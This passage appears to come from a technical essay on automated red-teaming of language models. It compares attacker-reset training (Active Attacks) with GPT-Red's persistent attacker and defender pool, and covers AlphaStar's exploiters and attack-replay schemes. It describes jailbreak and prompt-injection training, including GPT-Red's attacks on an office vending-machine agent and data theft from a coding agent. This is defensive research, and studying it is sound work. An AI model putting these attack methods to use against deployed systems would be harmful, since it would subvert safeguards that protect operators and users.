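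Against the two defenders that had trained on neither set of prompts, Active Attacks succeeded about 1.2 to 1.5 times as often as the GFlowNet, but it did slightly worse against the original models. Its advantage is the variety of its prompts, which matters most after a defender has learned to block the obvious attacks. The examples that Yun and colleagues print also show this variety, with prompts from Active Attacks covering six of the judge's 11 categories of harm while the GFlowNet's all concern privacy.

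Fine-tuning the defender between rounds added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%. Resetting the attacker takes almost no time, but each fresh attacker gets only a fifth of the training that a single attacker would have had.

The prompts were also useful for larger models. After fine-tuning on prompts found against the smallest Qwen model, Llama 3.3 70B blocked 99.3% of the test attacks, compared with 70.5% after fine-tuning on GFlowNet prompts.

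These were easy attacks by the standards of most jailbreak research. Prompts were limited to 20 tokens, so the attacker mostly learned to ask short questions, and the defender's answers were limited to 30. The judge could also be too strict. One of the successful attacks printed in the paper is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the judge classed as harmful specialised advice. The researchers checked that the defender kept its general abilities but didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests, so some of the 99.7% may come from refusing too much.

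### Whether the reset or the defender update did the work

Yun and colleagues compared runs with both resets and defender updates to runs with neither. They also added both changes to REINFORCE and PPO, which made those attackers stronger too. None of these experiments separates the effects of the two changes.

The missing version would update the defender every 1,000 steps and keep training the same attacker. This is ordinary alternating co-training, so the comparison would show what resetting the attacker adds. A second version could clear the replay buffer but keep the attacker's weights. If it did as well as the full method, stale scores would have been the main problem, and resetting the weights would be unnecessary.

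Resetting the attacker against a fixed defender would probably help least. Each new attacker would start from the same point with the same reward function, so easy attacks would still earn the most reward.

The effect of the reset interval is unknown too, because every run used an interval of 1,000 steps. A short interval may end a round before the attacker has learned anything difficult, while a long one wastes training on attacks that already work and gives the attacker more time to specialise. Prompt variety rose over the first five rounds and then levelled off, but this doesn't show whether ten shorter rounds would have found more.

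A developer could instead decide by running the current attacker and the reference model against the current defender, and reset the attacker only if the reference model does better. This doesn't take many attempts. In MAGIC's case, 600 requests gave 23 successes for the trained attacker and 63 for the untrained one, which is too large a gap to be chance.

### When a fresh attacker can't get started

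Resets work only if the starting model can find some attacks that succeed, and this gets harder as the defender improves. One baseline in *Active Attacks* gives a rough idea of how much harder. The baseline is the same Qwen model fine-tuned on public collections of harmful prompts, so it is similar to a freshly reset attacker. Its prompts succeeded 1.55% of the time against the original defenders and 0.17% against the final ones.

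With a success-only reward and GRPO, the share of eight-attempt groups that give the attacker a learning signal would fall from about 12% to 1.4%. Yun and colleagues had an easier task because their judge gives graded scores, which let their attacker learn from failed attempts. But a sixth round would still begin with about a ninth of the first round's success rate.

This makes it hard to interpret the levelling off after five rounds. Yun and colleagues take it as a sign that five rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of attack, but the fresh attackers might instead have been too weak to find the rest in 1,000 steps. Giving the last attacker five times as long would help to distinguish between these explanations.

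Resetting the attacker to its original weights could remove the reward signal completely against stronger defenders. RL-Hammer's attacker, for example, never beat GPT-4o before training and nearly always did afterwards, so a reset would leave it with no reward.

A developer could instead reset the attacker to a later checkpoint, from after the head start, when it has learned to do the task but hasn't yet specialised against this defender. The best checkpoint would still write varied attacks and occasionally beat the current defender.

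### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind used resets in an earlier system, AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). AlphaStar trained a league of agents with different roles. The main agents learned to beat every opponent in the league and were never reset. Other agents, called main exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.

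When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against the main agents, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy of it in the league and reset the exploiter. The main agents kept playing against the saved copy, so they had to fix the weakness it had found. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. After saving a copy of a league exploiter, the program reset it with a probability of 25%.

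AlphaStar avoided the weak-start problem in two ways. It reset its exploiters to a model trained on human games that already played better than 84% of ranked human players. When an exploiter rarely beat the current main agents, it played against earlier versions of them, which gave it some wins to learn from.

AlphaStar also kept the old exploiters themselves, whereas Active Attacks keeps only the prompts its old attackers wrote. A saved prompt can become useless after one defender update, but a saved attacker can write new attacks in the same style and resume training if the defender becomes vulnerable to that style again.

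### GPT-Red keeps one attacker

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-Red in July 2026, keeping a single attacker throughout training and varying the defenders. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

Their evidence on how such an attacker develops comes from smaller, controlled runs. The attacker, an internal model without safety training, tried to make the defender, a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, break instructions from its developer. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to block a method and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks came first, and some of the strongest and most complex appeared only late in training.

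These recoveries show that an attacker can move on from a blocked method without a reset. But the conditions favoured the attacker, which was the larger model and could reason about its strategy. A 1.5-billion-parameter attacker that writes 20-token prompts has far fewer ways to recover.

Wallace and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers were better against nearly all the defenders, including early ones, so the attacker was gaining general skill and not just adapting to the latest defender. By contrast, MAGIC's attacker became less successful against unfamiliar models late in training. Keeping the attacker can therefore preserve either its skill or its flaws, depending on how the training goes.

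The controlled runs also helped the defender, whose robustness to attacks it hadn't trained on rose faster and ended higher than when it trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its attacks.

### What the pool of defenders adds

With only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, led the attacker to look for each model's weaknesses. When the attacker was trained alone against a fixed defender, it got better against that defender but worse against others, and its attacks were more likely to collapse. These observations come from preliminary experiments without published figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

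In one published test, researchers took the attacks an early version of GPT-Red had found against each of nine fixed defenders and tried them on the other eight. Many of the attacks worked on some models but not others, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence that the attacker was adapting to its opponent.

Differences in overall robustness could also cause some of these failures, because an attack that beats a weak defender may fail on a strong one without being adapted to either. The clearest sign of adaptation would be an attack that beats a strong defender but fails on a weaker one. Even that wouldn't show how much variety the pool added, because the test doesn't include an attacker trained on a single defender for comparison.

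RL-Hammer's joint training favours attacks that beat both models. GPT-Red instead faces one chosen defender from its pool at a time and can test drafts on it, so an attack that works only on that defender earns full reward. This should produce more varied attacks, but it gives the attacker less incentive to look for a weakness that the strongest defender shares with the others.

A pool can also hide an attacker's lack of progress against the newest defender. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 10% of attempts against each of nine older defenders and 0.1% against the newest, and the program picks a defender at random for each group of eight attempts. About 51% of all groups would be informative, which looks healthy, but fewer than one in 600 of those would come from the newest defender. Developers need to record the success rate separately for each defender, because the average would conceal the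 result against the newest one, which they care about most.

### How strong GPT-Red became

GPT-Red found more working attacks than people did against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.5, without attack training, roughly matched the people when it had one attempt and did better when it could test its drafts, but not as well as GPT-Red.

In a second, more direct comparison, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept going. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, resetting it would have lost the skill that the hard tasks required.

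GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item, order a costly new item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI restarted its attacker in one sense, since it trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 rather than from the weights of any of its several earlier attackers. This kind of restart loses the old attacker's specialised training but gains the abilities of a better general model. It is less risky than the restart in Active Attacks, which always returns to the same small model while the defender gets stronger.

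### Whether a more robust defender teaches the attacker more

Wallace and colleagues expect what they call a flywheel, in which each more robust model provides a "better learning signal" for the next attacker, which then helps make the next model more robust. But a more robust defender leaves the attacker with sparser rewards and fewer successes to learn from, which suggests a worse learning signal.

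As the defender becomes more robust, the attacker's reward can become both rarer and more informative for a while. A defender that falls to simple attacks gives the attacker plenty of reward for writing them and little reason to try anything else. Once the defender learns to block them, each success is more likely to reveal something new. The two models keep improving each other only while there are enough successes to learn from.

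GPT-5.6 may still be within that range. GPT-Red's success rate against it was below 4% in the competition scenarios. At a 4% success rate, if all the scenarios were equally difficult, 28% of groups of eight would be informative, which is enough for training.

Other tests found more weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test set. Some of the apparent failures are grading mistakes, but an attacker would probably still find plenty of reward in these test sets.

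The decisive test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and see whether it becomes stronger than GPT-Red. The published results do not include this test. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks then helped to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one hard class of direct injections, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This supports the half of the flywheel in which a better attacker produces a better defender, but only the small controlled runs support the half in which a better defender produces a better attacker.

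### Replaying old attacks to the defender

Whether developers reset the attacker or keep it, the defender can forget how to block old attacks once they no longer appear in training. A reset attacker would then earn reward for rediscovering them, and training would repeat the same cycle of attacks and defenses.

DACE prevents this by mixing old attacks into the defender's training. For each saved attack it keeps a count of successes s and failures f, and estimates the attack's current chance of success as

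(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.67. The success and failure counts both shrink by 10% every round, so older results matter less. The program mostly replays attacks with high estimates but sometimes picks ones it has rarely tested. It deletes an attack when the estimate falls below 0.45 and the two counts add up to more than two. A new attack therefore survives one failure but is deleted if it fails in two successive rounds.

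Replay helps the defender keep resisting old attacks, but it doesn't help the attacker explore. Yu and colleagues tested this by removing one part of DACE at a time. Without replay, the attacker still covered 99.1% of the grid of attack types, but the defender became much more vulnerable to early attacks. Without the reward for using neglected parts of the grid, coverage fell to 34.7%, although the defender retained its resistance to old attacks about as well as in the full system.

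In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one model as both attacker and defender and replay its failures in each role. Their system, SSP, saves attacks that the defender failed to block and goals on which the attacker failed. When choosing what to replay, it favours the items with the lowest rewards and those it has rarely replayed. Removing replay raised the average success rate of six outside attack methods from 2.0% to 5.1% against a Qwen defender and from 2.1% to 4.6% against a Llama defender.

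That experiment removed both kinds of replay together, though their effects may differ greatly. Replaying a successful attack gives the defender something to correct, but replaying a goal on which the attacker always fails may only produce another group of zero rewards. SSP's judge reduces this problem by giving graded scores. With a success-only reward, replaying failed goals would return a stalled attacker to the goals from which it learns least.

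### Comparing the two approaches

| | Active Attacks | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker at the start | 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen | GPT-5.5 |
| Training | about 24 hours | comparable to a production model's reinforcement learning |
| Attacks | prompts of up to 20 tokens | mostly prompt injections, which it can test and revise |
| Defenders | one at a time, with updates between rounds | many, training at the same time |
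| Protection against narrowing | resets and defender updates | variety of defenders and tasks |
| Main missing test | defender updates without resets | the same attacker with resets |

Active Attacks is easy for a small team to reproduce, but its results come from weak attackers and defenders that were easy to break at first. GPT-Red's results come from much stronger models and more realistic tasks, but they depend on resources that few developers have, including a series of earlier defenders and an attacker that starts with considerable skill.

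Neither group tested its final defender against a fresh attacker trained against that defender. Yun and colleagues tested their final defenders with prompts from attackers trained earlier, and Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red and with attacks written by people.

Developers could combine the two approaches by keeping the main attacker, periodically starting a second one from the reference model, and training both against the same pool of defenders. If the fresh attacker found new attacks, developers could use them to train the main attacker and the defender. If it never succeeded, they would have used some extra computing time but would still have the stronger attacker.
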